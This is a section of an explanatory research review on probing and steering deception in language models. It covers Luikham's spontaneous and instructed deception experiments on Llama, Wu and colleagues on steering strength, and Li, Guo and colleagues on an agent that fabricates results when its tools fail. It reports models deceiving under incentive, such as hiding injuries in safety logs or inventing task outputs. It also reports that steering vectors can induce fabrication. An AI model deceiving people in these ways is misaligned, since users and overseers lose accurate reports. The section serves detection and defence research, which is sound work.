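### Steering spontaneous and instructed deception

In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Josiah Luikham tested both reading and steering on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each prompt described a situation and a true fact, and a user then asked about the fact. The instructed version told the model to answer honestly, make up something false or omit relevant information. The spontaneous version had no such instruction but gave the model a motive to deceive. For example, the model compiles a factory's safety logs, and reporting an injury would bring heavy fines. GPT-4.1 Mini judged whether the spontaneous answers were honest.

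Luikham trained probes in each setting and tested them in both. These are the results at layer 35, where balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on honest and on deceptive examples:

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed, answer | Instructed, answer | 1.000 | 100% |
| Spontaneous, answer | Instructed, answer | 0.999 | 98.0% |
| Spontaneous, answer | Spontaneous, answer | 0.981 | 93.4% |
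| Instructed, end of prompt | Spontaneous, answer | 0.918 | 89.3% |
| Spontaneous, end of prompt | Spontaneous, end of prompt | 0.604 | 53.0% |

Probes trained on spontaneous deception transferred almost perfectly to instructed deception, while transfer in the other direction was somewhat worse. The gap was much wider for probes that had to classify the type of answer. A probe of this kind trained on instructed examples identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, but over 99% of honest answers. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that learns them also works on more obvious cases.

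The cosine of about 0.5 between the two settings' mean differences, mentioned earlier, comes from the answer tokens. At layer 35, it was 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with 0.011 expected by chance. At the last token of the prompt, it was 0.052 for fabrication and 0.008 for omission.

For the steering test, Luikham scaled the mean differences to a standard length and added them to the activations at layers 19 to 32 for every token. Six random directions served as a control. The judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for fabrication and omission. The table shows the average scores on spontaneous prompts when the direction was subtracted (−1) or added (+1):

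| Source of the direction | Fabrication, −1 | Fabrication, +1 | Omission, −1 | Omission, +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.2 | 6.2 | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| Instructed, end of prompt | 1.3 | 84.8 | 17.4 | 75.5 |
| Spontaneous, end of prompt | 3.6 | 45.9 | 14.0 | 87.8 |
| Instructed, answer | 2.0 | 41.0 | 26.3 | 70.6 |
| Spontaneous, answer | 20.4 | 40.8 | 55.2 | 77.8 |
| Random | 4.1–10.5 | 3.9–7.3 | 44.7–59.9 | 37.1–51.7 |

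The strongest result is that the direction raised fabrication from 6.2 to 84.8, while random directions left it between 3.9 and 7.3. The answers stayed coherent, with an average rating of 97 out of 100. The direction came from instructed deception, but these prompts contained no instruction to deceive, so the two settings must share some of the mechanisms that produce fabrication.

Steering also worked on prompts with instructions. When the model had been told to fabricate, subtracting the instructed direction lowered the score from 91.0 to 6.9, and subtracting the spontaneous direction lowered it to 37.8. When the model had been told to be honest, adding the instructed direction raised the score from 0.4 to 78.3, and adding the spontaneous direction raised it to 22.4.

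Spontaneous fabrication was too rare for the average scores to show clearly whether steering suppresses it, so Luikham looked only at the scenarios in which the model had fabricated without steering. Subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of these answers honest, and subtracting the spontaneous direction made 86% honest. But random directions also made 35% honest on average, so many of these fabrications were easy to disrupt. The exact percentages are consistent with a sample of only 29 scenarios.

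Deception was easiest to detect at a different position from the one that gave the best steering direction. At the end of a spontaneous prompt, a probe barely beat guessing, but the mean difference from that token steered well. Both can happen because AUROC depends on the gap between the means relative to the spread, while steering uses only the direction of the gap, and the researcher chooses how far to push. If scores are normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.60 corresponds to a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations. Averaging many examples can still reveal the direction of such a small gap, and steering can then push activations much further along it than they usually go.

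The random control is limited because random directions disturb the model less in general than the instructed fabrication direction does. Adding random directions raised perplexity on ordinary text from 4.8 to about 5.2, while adding the fabrication direction raised it to 9.1. The control shows that adding an arbitrary vector of this size is not enough to cause fabrication, but a direction for some unrelated concept would be a stricter comparison. The scores also depend on the judge, which agreed with a human on 85% of fabrication labels and 82% of omission labels.

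### How hard to push

The same push can be strong in one model and weak in another. Adding a vector of length 5 at a right angle to an activation of length 100 turns it by 2.9 degrees, but an activation of length 10 turns by 27 degrees. Since the next block mostly responds to direction, it makes sense to set the strength as a fraction c of the activation's norm:

h′ = h + c|h|v

where v is the steering direction, scaled to length one.

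Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, showed that using a fixed steering coefficient in raw units can make comparisons between models misleading. They steered models towards concepts such as Paris and measured how much more likely related words became. Larger Qwen3 models seemed easier to steer, but the same coefficient moved activations by 12% to 27% of their norm, depending on the model, with no clear relation to model size.

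The researchers then set the steering strength relative to the norm and used separate concepts to choose the layer and strength. Steering still worked at every size, but the trend was no longer significant. The apparent trend also disappeared when they changed only the measure of success, or only the way they chose the layer and strength, so the raw units weren't its only cause.

The effect of steering also rose with strength only up to a low or intermediate level, then fell as steering degraded the model's output. A test at a single strength can therefore miss a real effect by steering too weakly or too strongly. Al Zami and colleagues set the strength for their deception directions relative to the norm and compared the directions at c = 0.3, the largest value at which none of them broke the model.

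Raw units are less of a problem within one layer of one model. In the four models from *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, for example, activation norms vary so little in the later layers that a fixed coefficient is close to a fixed fraction of the norm. Luikham doesn't report the norms, so we can't compare the strength of those pushes with that of pushes in other studies, but the comparison with random directions in the same model is still valid.

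Wu and colleagues point out that even pushing by a fixed fraction of the activation's length doesn't guarantee the same effect. The push can also be far larger than the natural difference between honest and deceptive activations. In the 8,192-dimensional example, a typical activation has length 135 and the class means lie 5 apart. Pushing with c = 0.3 moves the activation by about 40, eight times the distance between the means. If the model then lies, this shows that a large push can cause lying, but not that the natural difference does. The swaps in *Pretty Linear Liars* avoid this problem because each new value comes from a real example.

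### Detecting a difference without knowing its kind

In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied an AI agent that deceives without being told to. They gave Qwen3-14B tasks that it couldn't complete properly, for instance because a tool was broken or a file didn't exist. The model could either report the problem or make something up. For each run, they found the first step that revealed which it would do, and used only activations from earlier steps.

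Their detector uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two whole distributions instead of looking for a direction. With a suitable kernel (a function that measures how similar two examples are), the MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical, so it can detect a difference in direction, length, spread or anything else. In the earlier example, it could detect the longer activations of case A, the turned ones of case B and the greater scatter of case C, where every linear probe fails. But a high score doesn't show which of these differences it detected.

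The detector predicted deception well, with an AUROC of 0.894 when it used all the steps before the decisive one and 0.904 when it left out the last seven. When Li and colleagues applied the detectors from the start of each run, the average AUROC rose from 0.512 after one step to 0.800 after ten.

Averaging could contribute to these results independently of deception. The detector's input is an average over all the steps in a window, and averages over more steps vary less. If deceptive runs tend to have more steps before the decisive one, the two classes would differ in spread even if their individual activations didn't. Repeating the test on activations scaled to length one, and on norms alone, would help narrow down what the detector responds to.

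For steering, Li and colleagues switched to mean differences. When the detector flagged a run, they added twice the honest-minus-deceptive difference at every layer. Of the 216 flagged runs that would have been deceptive, 121 became honest and 7 became invalid. Of the 48 flagged runs that would have been honest, 13 became deceptive. Over the whole test set, the share of honest runs rose from 50% to 71.6%.

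The mean difference clearly affects the agent's behaviour, but this doesn't show that the detector relies on it, since the detector can use many other differences. Li and colleagues also don't report a comparison with random directions. In Luikham's experiment, random pushes turned about a third of spontaneous fabrications honest, so part of Li and colleagues' 56% success rate might come from simply disturbing the agent.

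### What successful and failed steering establish

Successful steering shows that changing activations along a direction can change the behaviour at the chosen layers, tokens and strength. The evidence is stronger if pushing the opposite way has the opposite effect, if random and unrelated directions of the same length don't produce the same change, and if the text stays coherent. Luikham's result for the instructed fabrication direction meets most of these conditions.

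Successful steering along a direction doesn't establish that the model normally relies on that direction when it deceives. Steering can produce behaviour that usually has another cause, especially if it takes activations outside their natural range. It also doesn't show that the direction represents deception, because a direction that means "follow the instruction to make something up" would also increase fabrication. And because most studies steer with mean differences, their success is weak evidence about a probe's weight vector, which may be more than 70 degrees away from the mean difference.

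Adding a vector can change both an activation's norm and its direction, so we also can't tell from successful steering which of the two matters. Mehrafarin and Konstas separated them by rotating activations without changing their norm and by changing the norm without rotating them. The deception studies by Luikham and by Li and colleagues used neither method.

A failed attempt to steer the model is usually weaker evidence, because steering can fail even when the model uses the direction. The push may be too weak, or so strong that it ruins the text. For this reason, Zolfaghari warns against concluding from the inconclusive steering test on fine-tuned models that the direction has no effect. The push may also come at the wrong layer or token. Mehrafarin and Konstas raised Llama's accuracy to 80% by turning a single activation towards the average one that worked, but lowered it to 6% by doing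 the same at every generated token. The model may also store the same information along several directions, so that changing one isn't enough.

A failed intervention is more informative when the same intervention works along another direction under the same conditions. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, swaps along the unregularised probe's direction had no effect, but swaps along another direction at the same layer and token changed the predicted decade. So the method could detect an effect, and the probe had picked a direction that the model didn't use.
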